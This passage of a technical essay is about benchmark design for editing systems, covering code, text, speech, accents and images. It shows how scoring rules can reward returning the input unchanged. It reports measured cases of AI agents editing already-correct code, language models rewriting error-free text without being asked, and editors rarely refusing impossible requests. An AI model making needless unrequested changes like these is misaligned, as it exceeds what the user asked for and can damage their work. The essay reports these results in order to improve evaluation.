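An error rate of 37% is realistic for some attributes. *RIVET* (Alharthi, Koduru et al., 2026) presents a system that changes the apparent age or gender of a voice. The paper's age classifier, which only has to choose between young, adult and old, agreed with the labels of 62.8% of the original recordings in GLOBE, a large speech collection. Some of the disagreement comes from wrong labels, since a classifier of the same design reached 99.1% on a cleaner collection. But anyone filtering GLOBE would have to trust either the labels or the classifier, and neither is reliable.

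Running the copier may not reveal items that need no change. In SEAM-Bench, Gemma both filters the inputs and scores the outputs, so if it misclassifies a formal email as informal during filtering, it will do so again during scoring. The copier then gets 0, and good systems fail for correctly leaving the email alone. A second classifier, or a person reading a sample of the accepted inputs, can find such items.

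Borderline inputs cause a different problem. Gemma's answer counts as "yes" if its probability is at least 0.5. An input with a probability of 0.49 for "red" therefore passes the filter, and just recompressing the picture might raise that to 0.51. This matters most for edits that only add something, where a single answer has to switch. A stricter limit for inputs, such as 0.2, would prevent this but would discard more items.

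### Inputs that should stay as they are

If a filter perfectly selects inputs that need a change, a system never loses points for always making one. Yet people often submit inputs that need none, such as a clean paragraph to proofread or a report of a bug that somebody has already fixed. To test for needless editing, a benchmark also needs no-change items, whose correct output is the input itself.

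Inputs that need no change can be common among bug reports. *Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act* (Gloaguen, Mündler et al., 2026) cites a 2013 finding that duplicates can make up as much as 49% of all bug reports. Some duplicates describe bugs that have not been fixed, so the share of reports that need no change is lower.

The FixedBench benchmark takes 200 tasks from SWE-bench Verified and applies the correct repair before the agent starts. The agent still receives the original bug report. It passes if it leaves the program unchanged, although it may add tests or edit comments and documentation. An agent that memorised the repair during training gains nothing from it, because the program needs no further repair.

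Agents made needless changes in 35% to 65% of cases. How often they did so depended heavily on the prompt:

| Prompt | Sonnet 4.6: fixed code left alone | Sonnet 4.6: real bugs repaired | GPT-5.4 mini: fixed code left alone | GPT-5.4 mini: real bugs repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bug report only | 65.0% | 72.0% | 60.5% | 60.8% |
| Edit the code to address the report | 56.5% | 70.0% | 36.5% | 69.0% |
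| Reproduce the bug, then fix it | 65.5% | 71.5% | 47.5% | 67.5% |
| Reproduce the bug, then fix it or report that it is gone | 80.5% | 72.5% | 88.5% | 65.5% |

A developer who tested GPT-5.4 mini only on real bugs would choose the second prompt, which has the best repair rate but the worst record on working code. The differences in repair rate are within the margin of error. The largest effect in the table is the difference on working code, which is far outside that margin, and a benchmark of only real bugs cannot detect it.

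The last two prompts also show that agents often edit code they have identified as correct. Sonnet recognised that the bug was gone in about 80% of runs with either prompt, but it left the code alone far more often when told this was acceptable. Scores on no-change items are therefore of little use unless the benchmark publishes the exact instruction.

*Confident and Wrong* (Mehta, 2026) reports a similar but smaller test, with ten tasks and five attempts at each. All four models edited correct code in 60% to 90% of runs. GPT-5 did best, deliberately leaving the code alone in 40%. The editing rates are higher than in FixedBench, perhaps because Mehta counted any non-empty submission as a failure, or because the models and the agent program were different. Mehta also counted agents that ran out of steps separately from those that decided to submit nothing. This distinction is worth copying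 because, without it, an agent that ran out of steps would be credited with recognising that the code was correct.

No-change items can also reward a model for leaving alone anything that looks finished. Gloaguen and colleagues applied a faulty repair to 150 tasks, so that the code looked fixed but wasn't. Given only the bug report, Sonnet wrongly left the code as it was in 70.7% of cases and GPT-5.4 mini in 77.3%. The prompt that had worked best on fixed code raised these figures to 81.3% and 93.6%. A benchmark should therefore include some inputs that only look finished. In the email set, one could be a chatty message that opens with "Dear Sir or Madam" and closes with "Yours faithfully."

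### Proofreading text that has no errors

*Edit-level Majority Voting Mitigates Over-Correction in LLM-based Grammatical Error Correction* (Goto, Sakai and Watanabe, 2026) describes the equivalent problem in proofreading, where language models rewrite grammatical sentences to make them more fluent. *CLFEC*, a benchmark for correcting professional Chinese, includes a separate set of error-free paragraphs to measure this. Kai, Zhang and colleagues (2026), who built it, ran three commercial proofreading products on published professional text and confirmed an average of 4.06 errors per 10,000 characters. At that rate, a typical benchmark paragraph of 466 characters would have about 0.2 errors, so most would have none. The real rate is higher, because proofreading software misses errors and drafts have more errors than published text. But the benchmark has 49 errors per 10,000 characters, twelve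 times the confirmed rate, because they had to insert errors to have enough to test. A proofreader that does well at that density may still do a lot of damage to ordinary documents.

They counted edits per 100 characters. These are some of the results, next to the number of edits that were actually needed:

| System | Paragraphs with mixed errors | Error-free paragraphs |
|---|---|---|
| Edits needed | 0.72 | 0.00 |
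| Qwen3-4B, simple prompt | 0.24 | 0.23 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, two passes with web search | 1.29 | 1.15 |
| GLM-4.7, as an agent | 0.55 | 0.15 |

DeepSeek's rate amounts to about five edits in an error-free paragraph of average length. The models often justified such edits by calling the new wording "more formal" or "more standard." Qwen's rate on error-free paragraphs is modest, but its rate on faulty ones is almost the same, so it hardly distinguishes between them. GLM makes nearly four times as many edits in paragraphs with errors as in those without.

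### Requests that nobody could carry out

An impossible request differs from one that the input already satisfies. If a user asks an image editor for a red car and the car is already red, the editor should return the same picture. But returning the same picture is a poor response to a request to dry out the third pond from the left when there is only one pond, because the user still doesn't know what went wrong.

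*Visual Abstention in Unified Multimodal Models* (Shi, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tests this with Draw-or-Decline, a set of 1,050 pairs of requests. Each pair has one possible and one impossible request, and the two share a picture or an instruction so that a system can't recognise the impossible ones by their style. In the maze pairs, for example, the instruction is always to draw the path from start to finish, and the two mazes differ by a single cell, which blocks the only route in one of them.

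The benchmark reports the share of possible edits done correctly and the share of impossible ones refused. A system that refuses everything gets 0 for edits, and one that always draws something without comment gets 0 for refusals. A system that copies the input gets 0 for both, because returning the input unchanged doesn't count as a refusal. This rule avoids a flaw in τ-bench's airline tasks, where an agent could pass a task with an impossible request by staying silent.

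The best editor of the eight models tested, UniREdit-BAGEL, completed 68.4% of the possible edits and refused 0.4% of the impossible ones. A reminder that refusal was allowed raised its refusals to only 5.2%. The same reminder raised BAGEL's refusals from 0% to 55.0%, while its editing success fell from 36.8% to 34.7%. Shi and colleagues then trained a version of BAGEL on pairs of possible and impossible requests. It completed 74.3% of the edits, refused 93.0% of the impossible requests and wrongly refused 0.8% of the possible ones. The training may have taught it what this benchmark's impossible requests look like, but the result shows that a model can get better at refusing without getting worse at editing.

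### Two scores instead of one

A benchmark that mixes items that need a change with items that don't should report a separate score for each kind and never pool them. The following scores are invented. An over-editor is a system that rewrites every email, including those that were fine.

| System | Emails that need a change | Emails that need none | Pooled, 95% need a change | Pooled, 50% need a change |
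|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copier | 0 | 100 | 5.0 | 50.0 |
| Over-editor | 90 | 5 | 85.8 | 47.5 |
| Good editor | 85 | 90 | 85.3 | 87.5 |

The over-editor ranks above the good editor when the benchmark has few no-change items, and the copier ranks above the over-editor when there are as many no-change items as ordinary ones. The systems behave the same way in both cases, so the difference comes only from the proportions the benchmark builder chose. Separate scores for the two kinds of item don't depend on those proportions, and readers who know how often their own users submit finished emails can weight the scores accordingly. Impossible requests need a third score because they call for a different response from either kind.

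No-change items are easy to make because any reference answer can serve as an input. FixedBench uses correct repairs, and the email benchmark could use the human-written formal versions of its informal emails. The instruction should be identical for both kinds of item, or a system could tell them apart without reading the email. The no-change set also has to be large enough to give a reasonably precise result. With 200 items, the margins of error in FixedBench were plus or minus 4 to 7 percentage points, and with 20 items they would be about three times as wide.

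### Applying the same edit twice

The system's own output is another source of no-change items. Once the system has made an email formal, repeating the instruction on the result should change nothing. Mathematicians call an operation idempotent if doing it twice has the same effect as doing it once (*f*(*f*(*x*)) = *f*(*x*)). The test needs no reference answers, so it works on any input.

An idempotence test, which checks that repeating an edit changes nothing further, only suits instructions that describe an end state. "Make the voice happy" does, but "raise the pitch" and "add a tree" legitimately produce something new each time. A system that returns its input unchanged passes the test, as does one that answers every request with the same sentence, so only items on which the first edit succeeded should count.

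Alharthi and colleagues use idempotence to train RIVET, a system that encodes a recording as a set of numbers and decodes them back into speech. Ideally, encoding the new speech would give the same numbers, so the training adds a penalty equal to the squared distance between the two sets. To test the effect, they rebuilt recordings of 20 speakers 20 times in a row, using each output as the next input. RIVET's voices stayed closer to the originals than those produced without the penalty, which quickly drifted away.

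Greater stability did not always come with better editing. Compared with an otherwise identical system, RIVET raised the success rate for gender edits on GLOBE from 77.2% to 85.9%, but for age edits only from 39.9% to 40.6%. On the cleaner collection, which neither system had seen in training, the success rate for age edits was lower with RIVET (30.1%) than with the other system (33.6%).

The 20 rounds only rebuild the voice, so they don't show what happens when somebody repeats an instruction such as "make this speaker sound old." A benchmark could test that, but it would have to allow for damage from the encoding. *Encoder-Decoder Manifold Alignment for Idempotent Generation* (2026) describes the same damage in images, where a mismatch between encoder and decoder alters features that nobody asked to edit. For speech, the evaluator could make two new versions of the edited recording, one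 by repeating the instruction and one by rebuilding it without an edit. If repeating the instruction changes the voice much more than rebuilding does, the system is editing a voice that already sounds old.

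## Measuring whether the requested change was made

If every test item needs a change, returning the input unchanged is always wrong, but a system that does this loses points only if the metric measures whether the change was made. Quality and intelligibility scores don't measure that. Accent conversion is a good example because several research groups have scored the original recordings alongside the converted ones.

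### Natural, clear and still accented

An accent converter might take a recording of someone speaking English with a Hindi accent and make it sound American, while keeping the words and the voice. Bai, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *CosyAccent*, compared five versions of three converters. Listeners rated naturalness and strength of accent out of 100, and speech recognition software trained on native speakers supplied the word error rates:

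| Recording | Naturalness (higher is better) | Word error rate (lower is better) | Accentedness (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, unconverted | 65.8 | 15.9% | 50.5 |
| FramAN | 58.1 | 21.5% | 44.1 |
| TokAN, own timing | 63.6 | 16.2% | 29.4 |
| TokAN, original length | 57.3 | 16.7% | 32.0 |
| CosyAccent, own timing | 64.6 | 13.0% | 31.0 |
| CosyAccent, original length | 61.0 | 13.3% | 35.2 |

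The unconverted recordings score highest on naturalness, although their lead over the best converter is within the margin of error. They also have fewer word errors than three of the five converted versions. Only the last column shows that they were not converted.

*PHONOS* (Quamer, Tseng and colleagues, 2026) found the same with a real-time converter meant to hide where a speaker comes from. Listeners rated the quality of the original Indian-English recordings 3.83 out of 5 and the converted ones 3.49, while the word error rate rose from 11% to 24%. *Evaluating Methods for Ground-Truth-Free Foreign Accent Conversion* (Huang and Toda, 2023) had earlier tested six versions of three methods, and the original recordings scored better than all six on both measures.

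Speech from better converters can score better than the original recordings. In *Controllable Accent Normalization via Discrete Diffusion*, Bai, Du and colleagues (2026) tested eight newer versions on the same kind of recordings. All eight had fewer word errors than the originals, and listeners rated five of them as more natural than the originals.

Neither word error rate nor naturalness ratings measure accent well. Across the eight rows of Huang and Toda's results, word error rate correlated at only 0.44 with how accented the speech sounded. Naturalness ratings, by contrast, can include the accent itself. *How Should We Evaluate Naturalness for Synthetic Speech with a Foreign Accent?* (2026) reports that native English listeners tended to give lower naturalness scores to speakers with stronger Japanese accents. A converter may therefore score higher on naturalness partly because it removed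 the accent, and adding its naturalness and accent scores together would count that part of the gain twice.

Some papers don't compare their output with the original recordings. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive and High-Fidelity Matching Algorithm for Retrieval-Based Accent Conversion*, report a word error rate of 8.35% for a Hindi-accented speaker, the lowest in their comparison. Their comparison tables have no row for the unconverted speech, so a reader can't tell whether conversion made this speaker easier or harder to understand.

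### Four ways to score the change

A benchmark therefore needs a separate measure of target success. For accents there is no agreed one: *Pairwise Evaluation of Accent Similarity in Speech Synthesis* (2025) calls the question under-researched. Most measures, for accents and for other attributes, are of four kinds:

| Measure | Example | Score of an unchanged input | How an output can pass without the right change |
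|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier | Share of outputs labelled "American" | The share of inputs that already get this label | Processing that happens to push the label over |
| Similarity to a target example | Distance from a native speaker's recording | The input's own distance, which is rarely the worst possible | Returning the example itself |
| Detection of an element | A laugh is present, or a word is gone | 0, if someone checked the input | Adding the element to anything, or deleting everything |
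| Movement from the source | Rise in the probability of "American" | Exactly 0 | A tiny movement, if any rise counts |

The classifier's starting point can be surprisingly high. Halychanskyi, Churchwell and colleagues (2025), in *FAC-FACodec*, scored recordings by the probability that a classifier gave to American English. They list each score after conversion together with the change from the original, so subtracting one from the other gives the score of the untouched speech:

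| Speaker's accent | Original recording | After the strongest conversion |
|---|---|---|
| Hindi | 6.0 | 76.6 |
| Vietnamese | 53.1 | 88.6 |
| Chinese | 81.7 | 93.0 |
| Arabic | 85.0 | 94.4 |
| Spanish | 93.7 | 95.9 |
| Korean | 99.1 | 90.6 |
| Average | 69.8 | 89.9 |

A system that returned every recording unchanged would score almost 70 out of 100. Scores for Korean-accented speech can barely rise, because the classifier already rates the original recordings as almost certainly American. Halychanskyi and colleagues sensibly treat the classifier only as a guide to trends, but a trend is hard to see when scores start near the maximum.

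The classifier can also respond to processing that has nothing to do with the request. Quamer and colleagues ran the Indian-English recordings through their system's encoder and decoder without the accent-changing step, so the system only rebuilt the audio. The share that the classifier labelled as native rose from 13.5% to 57.5%, half the distance to American speech. Listeners' average rating on a nine-point scale of accentedness only went from 5.00 to 4.89, a tenth of the distance to the 3.90 they gave genuine American recordings.

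Rebuilding a recording without editing it sometimes changes the accent audibly. In the test by Bai, Du and colleagues, resynthesising speech with all its original units lowered accentedness from 48.5 to 38.4. Whether or not rebuilding changes the accent, a speech benchmark needs two baseline rows, one for the untouched recording and one for the recording rebuilt without an edit. The second shows how much of a converter's score comes from rebuilding the audio.

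Splitting recordings evenly among several target accents limits what a copier can score. In *Multi-sample Synthetic Supervision for Accent Conversion*, Qu, Panariello and colleagues (2026) assigned 3,000 English recordings to six target accents, 500 to each. If the assignment was unrelated to how each recording sounded, a copier would match the assigned accent at most about 16.7% of the time, whatever the classifier's biases. Two of the six systems tested scored 18.6% and 19.1%, so on this measure they did hardly better than a copier could.

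*Partial Accent-Control Editing in Frozen Speech Representations for Accent Conversion* (Qu, Panariello and colleagues, 2026), from the same group, uses a different design. Each speaker has one of six accents, and the system converts the recording to each of the other five. A copier is scored as correct only when the classifier misidentifies the original accent, and then for only one of the five requests. If the classifier misidentified 22% of the originals, the copier would score 4.4%, the same as the system's most cautious setting. The paper's other four measures all compare the output with the source recording, so a copy would score perfectly on them.

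Measuring the change from input to output removes the need for such calculations, because a system that returns its input unchanged scores 0 by definition. *Streaming Non-Autoregressive Model for Accent Conversion and Pronunciation Improvement* (2025) runs its accent classifier on both the original and the converted speech and treats the difference as the effect of the conversion. Qu and colleagues do the same subtraction for each recording. Their two weakest systems raised the probability of the requested accent by 1.7 and 2.2 percentage points, and these gains are easier to interpret than 18.6% and 19.1%.

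Subtracting doesn't fix a bad classifier, however. StarGANv2-VC moved the most in that test and had the highest classifier accuracy (45.5%), but listeners gave it the lowest rating for similarity to the requested accent, 1.93 out of 5. The listeners may not have judged accent alone either. They ranked the systems for accent in nearly the same order as for naturalness, and they gave 2.94 to one of the two systems that had hardly moved. With only ten listeners and 12 source recordings, it's hard to know which of these results to trust. Unconverted recordings in the listening test would have shown how highly listeners rate good audio when the accent hasn't changed.

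Measuring an output's similarity to a target example also requires the unchanged input's score for comparison. A common metric for accents estimates which speech sounds occur at each moment of a recording and measures the distance from a native version of the same sentence. In the *CosyAccent* results, this distance was 0.51 for the original recordings and 0.49 for FramAN's outputs. FramAN had therefore barely changed the pronunciation, though it did plenty of damage to naturalness and intelligibility. Without the score for the original recordings, 0.49 could be mistaken for a fair result.

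### The thresholds in SpeechEditBench

A benchmark that reports the percentage of successful edits has to turn these measures into a yes or no. The speech-editing benchmark by Zhang and colleagues does this for seven kinds of edit, with a separate rule for each. Its appendix has no row for an unchanged recording, but the rules are precise enough to work out most of one:

| Task | Items | What counts as success | Unchanged recording |
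|---|---|---|---|
| Words: replace, insert or delete | 600 | The new words are present, or the old ones are gone, or both | 0 |
| Speaker: match another voice | 200 | Similarity of at least 0.50 to the target speaker's embedding | Close to 0 |
| Emotion | 1,400 | The judge model names the target emotion | The judge's rate of false alarms |
| Style, such as storytelling or broadcast | 600 | The judge gives the target style at least 3 out of 4 | Possibly above 0 |
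| Speed, pitch or stress | 600 | At least 5% shorter or longer; at least 0.3 semitone higher or lower; any gain in prominence | 0 |
| Breaths, laughs, coughs and sighs | 400 | The judge scores the sound at least 2 out of 3 after adding it, at most 1 after removing it | 0, if the judge is consistent |
| Noise and room sound | 500 | Two quality scores rise; or the echo is close to the target; or the software recognises the requested background | 0, except perhaps for echo |

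The remaining 400 items combine two or three edits, and all of them have to succeed.

The success rule for breaths and laughs suits its test items. The benchmark tests adding a laugh only on recordings that the judge scored 0 or 1 for laughter, and success requires a score of at least 2. An unchanged recording can therefore pass only if the judge scores it higher the second time.

An unchanged recording can pass a style item. Zhang and colleagues kept a recording if its main style scored at least 3 and led the next style by at least one point. A recording that scores 4 for storytelling and 3 for drama meets that condition. If the instruction is to make it dramatic, the recording already has the required drama score of 3. Requiring the target style to score at most 1 beforehand would prevent this.

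The test for added echo has a similar weakness. The scorer estimates how long sound takes to die away and accepts anything from 0.8 to 1.2 times the target range, without checking that the echo has changed. If the original already had roughly the echo of a small room, it could pass unchanged when the request is for small-room echo. But for background noise, the score for the requested scene must rise by at least 0.03, so an unchanged recording fails.

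The score for returning every recording unchanged is hardest to calculate on the emotion task. The target emotion always differs from the original, so an unchanged recording passes only when the judge mistakes its emotion for the target. The only way to find out how often that happens is to run the evaluation on unchanged recordings. This baseline matters when models score low. Ming-UniAudio, the weakest of the eight general speech models, had 5.3% target success on emotion, and without the baseline we can't tell whether that is better than returning the input unchanged.

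### Changes that are too small or beside the point

A system that returns its input unchanged scores 0 on speed and pitch, but a very small change is enough to pass. A pitch shift of 0.3 semitone counts, though it is less than a third of the step between neighbouring piano keys and would take a voice from 200 to only about 203.5 hertz. The speed rule compares total durations, so a ten-second recording counts as faster if half a second of silence is cut, even though the speech itself is no faster.

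A program could pass many of these items by making the same change to every recording, without using the instruction. Playing a recording 6% faster shortens it to 94% of its length and raises the pitch by one semitone. Doing this to every recording would pass all 100 requests for faster speech and all 100 for higher pitch, a third of the 600 items in this task. Even if the program failed 15% of those because of recognition errors, its joint success would be 28%, higher than that of five of the eight speech models tested.

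A noise-removal edit passes if two automatic quality scores rise by any amount. An exact copy fails because neither score changes, but re-encoding the file could raise both by a thousandth, which is enough to pass. The rule for stress has the same fault. To choose a safer threshold, the benchmark builder could rebuild a few hundred recordings without editing them, measure how much the scores change, and set the threshold above nearly all of those changes. Only a listening test can show whether people hear a change of that size.

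The rules for editing words have the opposite problem: an output can pass even if it destroys the rest of the sentence. A deletion counts as successful if the output speech doesn't contain the deleted word. A system that answered every request with the same unrelated sentence would therefore pass nearly all 200 deletion items and score about a third on the task, higher than two of the eight models. If the instruction is to replace "counselled" with "advised," a recording of the single word "advised" passes. Zhang and colleagues compute the word error rate against the full edited sentence, but for these items they report it only as a diagnostic. These outputs would fail if the rate had to be at most 10%, as in the other tasks.

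### High target success with the words gone

In the other tasks, an output must also keep the words to count towards joint success, which is the product of the two pass-or-fail scores. This is one of several ways to combine scores, and it exposed a large gap:

| Model | Style: target success | Style: joint success | Emotion: target success | Emotion: joint success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mimo-Audio-Instruction | 77.5% | 0.5% | 42.4% | 0.9% |
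| Gemini-Live | 84.0% | 63.7% | 34.4% | 27.8% |
| Step-Audio-EditX | 54.0% | 49.7% | 9.3% | 7.7% |

Mimo-Audio-Instruction produced the requested style in about 465 of the 600 items but kept the words in about three of those. If target success were the only measure, it would rank first among the eight models at changing emotion. It resembles the random system in the email example, which returned a perfectly formal message about something else.

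Because joint success checks only the words, a speech synthesiser that read the transcript in a stock happy voice could pass the emotion items without using the original recording. The benchmark also measures how similar the voice is to the original speaker's, but this doesn't affect joint success.

Zhang and colleagues compared their automatic scores with human judgments of 240 outputs from the emotion, style and non-verbal sound tasks. Three people judged each output. The automatic joint score agreed with the majority in 68.8% of cases, while pairs of people agreed in 80.3%.

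For target success alone the agreement was 60.4%, and for emotion it was 51.3%, about the level expected from random guessing on a yes-or-no question. The sample deliberately mixed outputs that the judge had passed and failed, so these figures are not error rates for the whole benchmark. They suggest that joint success agrees better with people's ratings mainly because missing words are easy to notice. This does little to help detect a system that copies its input, because such a system keeps all the words and fails only on target success, the less reliable score.

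### Leaving one accent without reaching another

The size of a change doesn't show whether it was the requested one. An email that is no longer informal may have become formal, or it may have become gibberish. In image editing, Gourabathina and colleagues distinguished these outcomes by asking both whether a bicycle was still blue and whether it was now red. *AccentCanvas* (Kim, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) makes the same distinction for accents, and its system can also give American speakers a requested foreign accent.

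The first measure is the change in the probability that a classifier gives to American English. A negative number means that the output sounds less American. The second measure, Accent Arrival, converts each recording into a sequence of short speech units. It finds the longest series of units that the output and a reference recording of the same sentence share in the same order, then divides its length by that of the longer sequence. If the output is A B C D E and the reference is A B X D E F, they share A B D E, so the similarity is 4/6, or 0.67. Each output is assigned to the accent group with the highest similarity, and Arrival is the percentage of outputs assigned to the requested group.

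These are the results for turning American speech into a requested foreign accent. Listeners rated similarity to a recording with the target accent from 1 to 5:

| System | Change in probability of "American" | Accent Arrival | Listeners' rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| AccentCanvas | −0.207 | 13.3% | 3.44 |
| RWA | −0.260 | 6.7% | 1.22 |
| TokAN, adapted for this direction | −0.028 | 4.2% | 2.51 |
| Vevo-Style | −0.398 | 3.3% | 3.09 |

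Vevo-Style removed almost twice as much of the American accent as AccentCanvas, yet its outputs matched the requested accent a quarter as often. RWA also moved further from the American accent than AccentCanvas, but listeners gave its speech 1.08 out of 5 for naturalness, close to the minimum. Some of that movement may be damage, since badly distorted speech can also stop sounding American to a classifier. An unchanged recording would score 0 for movement and probably close to 0 for Arrival, though Kim and colleagues don't include one.

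In the other direction, from a foreign accent to an American one, the classifier's score measures arrival, because American is now the target. Vevo-Style and AccentCanvas have similar classifier scores, 0.433 and 0.424, but their Arrival scores are 54.8% and 84.4%. Listeners also preferred AccentCanvas, by 3.30 to 2.98. So two measures of arrival can disagree, and here the Arrival score, which compares the output with real recordings of the same sentence, matched the listeners' preference more closely.

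Checking whether the output has the requested accent also exposes a system that scores well on intelligibility without converting the speech. Kim and colleagues trained one version of their model only on synthetic speech. When asked for a foreign accent, this version made half as many word errors as the full version (8.5% against 17.1%) but reached the requested accent in only 1.7% of cases.

The full version's 13.3% is still low. If there are seven accent groups, six foreign and one American, random guessing would be right 14.3% of the time. AccentCanvas may rarely produce a convincing Korean or Spanish accent, or the measure may rarely detect one. Scoring real recordings of other speakers with those accents would help separate the two explanations.

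At the strongest setting in their second study, Qu and colleagues replaced every frame of the source with frames from real speakers of the target accent. The classifier recognised the target accent in 97.2% of the Vietnamese conversions but only 9.2% of the Korean ones. If genuine Korean-accented recordings also scored around 9%, the fault would be in the classifier, and no converter could do well on that part of the test.

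## Measuring what should stay the same without rewarding inaction

A good preservation score stays high when a system makes exactly the requested change, such as turning the blue car in a photograph red, and drops when the system damages something else. Some of the most common image scores drop even when the system makes only the requested change.

### Pixel distance over the whole picture

The simplest way to compare two pictures is pixel by pixel. L1 distance is the average difference between pixels in the same position. L2 distance, as image benchmarks often calculate it, is the average of the squared differences, so a few large differences count more than many small ones. Both are 0 when the pictures are identical. *ComplexBench-Edit* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) points out that a model can therefore get the best possible score by returning the original picture.

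Suppose the car fills a tenth of the photograph and pixel values run from 0 to 1. Turning the car red changes its pixels by 0.4 on average, so a perfect edit has an L1 distance of 0.04 from the original. An editor that leaves the car blue and adds faint noise everywhere, changing each pixel by 0.01, has a distance of 0.01. The copier, which returns the photograph unchanged, has a distance of 0, so ranking the three by lowest distance puts the only correct edit last.

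Whole-picture measures are still in use. *ICE-Bench* (Pan, He and colleagues, 2025), a test with 31 kinds of image generation and editing task, measures "source consistency" with L1 distance and embedding similarity over the entire image. On edits to a marked region, UltraEdit had the highest source consistency of the four models tested (0.953) and the lowest score for following the prompt (0.432). ACE++ scored 0.933 and 0.606. UltraEdit's lead in source consistency may come partly from preserving the rest of the picture and partly from not making the edit, and the measure can't distinguish between them.

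### Leaving out the region that should change

ComplexBench-Edit's remedy is to compare only the parts of the picture that no edit should touch. Its photographs come from a collection in which every object already has a box drawn around it. An object detector draws a second set of boxes on the edited picture. The scorer discards every pixel that lies inside any box from either set and averages the differences over the region *R* that remains:

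L1 = (1 / number of pixels in *R*) × sum over *R* of |original pixel − edited pixel|

The second set of boxes matters when the edit adds or moves an object, because the object's new position may lie outside the original boxes. If the detector misses the object there, a correct edit counts as damage.

Here are the earlier systems again, with a fourth that turns the car red but also repaints the sky. The sky fills 30% of the picture, and its pixels change by 0.2.

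| System | L1 over the whole picture | L1 outside the car |
|---|---|---|
| Copier | 0 | 0 |
| Blue car, faint noise everywhere | 0.010 | 0.010 |
| Perfect editor | 0.040 | 0 |
| Red car, repainted sky | 0.100 | 0.067 |

The mask stops the score from penalizing a perfect editor, but a model that returns the picture unchanged still gets 0, the best possible score. Wang and colleagues write that their measure avoids "unfairly rewarding models that perform no edits". By their formula, however, an unchanged picture ties with a perfect edit and beats any edit that alters even one background pixel.

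The results show why this matters. The benchmark gives three instructions per picture, and a judge model scores how well the system carried them out. The copier's row is a calculation from the scoring rules:

| Model | Editing score (higher is better) | L1 outside the boxes (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Copier | 0 | 0 |
| OmniGen | 22.2 | 0.038 |
| Step1X-Edit | 24.1 | 0.044 |
| Gemini | 36.7 | 0.060 |
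| Gemini with a written plan | 40.5 | 0.085 |
| SEED-LLAMA | 4.5 | 0.274 |

Wang and colleagues conclude that OmniGen offers the best balance between editing and preservation. Yet people preferred pictures from Gemini with a written plan to OmniGen's in 76% of comparisons. A large distance doesn't have to come from ambitious editing, since SEED-LLAMA damaged the background most and made almost none of the requested edits. The ranking also depends on the distance used. UltraEdit comes fourth on L1 but second on L2, probably because it makes many small changes where some rivals make fewer but larger ones.

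### What a mask hides

The boxes in ComplexBench-Edit cover every annotated object, including those that no instruction mentions. If an editor is told to make the car red and also deletes a dog, the deletion doesn't count as damage because the dog's pixels lie inside one of the original boxes. Every picture in the benchmark has at least three kinds of object, so there is always something an editor could ruin without penalty. Shadows cause the opposite error. If an instruction moves the car, its shadow should move too, but part of the shadow lies outside the boxes, and changes there count as damage.

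Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *EdiVal-Agent*, fix the problem of the dog. They also leave out all objects when they compare backgrounds, but they then compare each object that should be unchanged with its original and average the two results. Their benchmark applies three edits in a row to each of 572 pictures. If one of them replaces the background, the scorer ignores the background from then on. These are some of the scores, again with a calculated row for the copier:

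| Model | Consistency after one edit | First edit done | Consistency after three edits | All three edits done |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copier | 100 | close to 0 | 100 | close to 0 |
| FLUX.1-Kontext-dev | 95.3 | 60.0 | 90.2 | 16.6 |
| GPT-Image-1 | 81.0 | 73.1 | 75.5 | 38.4 |
| GPT-Image-1.5 | 94.5 | 75.2 | 88.5 | 40.1 |

FLUX.1-Kontext-dev has the highest consistency of the 16 models but ranks only eleventh overall. Its success rate falls from 60% to 17% over the three edits, while its consistency barely falls. GPT-Image-1.5 beats its predecessor on all four measures, which shows that a model can get much better at preservation without editing less.

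GPT-Image-1 lost consistency partly because it beautified pictures without being asked. Chen and colleagues rated visual quality with a model trained on human preferences, which gave the original photographs about 4.4 and GPT-Image-1's first edits 6.65. An unchanged copy gains no advantage on this measure, but needless beautification raises the score. They therefore also report the absolute change in quality score from the original, which was 2.27 for GPT-Image-1 and 0.22 for GPT-Image-1.5. An unchanged copy would score 0, so this is another preservation score and needs the same caution.

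Removing an object exposes whatever was behind it, and the original picture doesn't show what that area should look like. In *What Makes a 3D Scene Editable?*, Patro, Mehra and Bhatia (2026) address this problem for three-dimensional scenes, which can be viewed from many angles. They exclude from the comparison the areas the target covers before and after the edit, along with everything the edit newly exposes. They score the ring just outside the excluded region separately, because averaging over a large image would hide a narrow band of damage.

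Before testing any editor, Patro and colleagues deliberately damaged perfect edits and checked how the scores changed. A tint outside the target area had to lower the preservation score without raising the edit score, and an incomplete edit had to lower the edit score. Scoring an unchanged copy shows only whether the measure accepts an undamaged picture, so the tinted picture is needed to check whether it detects damage.

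One benchmark gives four scores: whether the edit happened, whether changes stayed inside the target region, whether the result looks the same from different angles, and whether everything else was preserved. An editor that does nothing would fail the first and score at or near the maximum on the other three. The best real system on those three scored 0.92, 0.91 and 0.89, but ranked second-to-last of eight at making the edit.

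Both papers also list the Pareto-optimal systems. A system is on this list if no other system is at least as good on every score and better on at least one. The list can't ensure that no model "games" the benchmark by excelling on one score alone, although Chen and colleagues use it for that purpose. A copier would almost certainly be on the list, because an editor could displace it only by matching its perfect preservation.

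### Four ways to compare the rest

The scorer can compare the two versions of the chosen region in three ways. Structural similarity (SSIM) compares the brightness, contrast and pattern of small windows at the same position in both versions. Embedding similarity works as it does for text, and a judge model rates the amount of unwanted change.

| Measure | Unchanged picture | Effect of shifting the picture slightly | Damage it may miss |
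|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel distance | 0, the best score | Large wherever there are edges or texture | None, but it also counts changes that nobody can see |
| SSIM | 1, the best score | Often large | Little, for the same reason |
| Embedding similarity | 1, the best score | Small | Fine detail and small objects |
| Judge model | Full marks, if the judge is accurate | Usually none | Small local changes |

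Troeshestova, Ustyuzhanin and Kastryulin (2026), in *When Text-to-Image Helps Editing*, happened to run a useful comparison of all four. The editors they studied build a picture from noise in 50 steps and consult the original photograph at every step. For a short stretch of steps, the researchers took away the photograph and the instruction and supplied a written description of the desired result. Doing this in steps 10 to 15 improved the editing. With FLUX2-Klein 4B, for example, the share of correct edits rose from 73.4% to 76.5%. The cost in preservation depended on the measure:

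| Steps without the photograph | Mean squared pixel error | SSIM outside the edited region | Embedding similarity, whole picture | Change in judge's score (out of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,882 | 0.81 | 0.913 | – |
| 10 to 15 | 2,570 | 0.78 | 0.906 | −0.08 |
| 35 to 44 | 5,005 | 0.78 | 0.905 | +0.03 |
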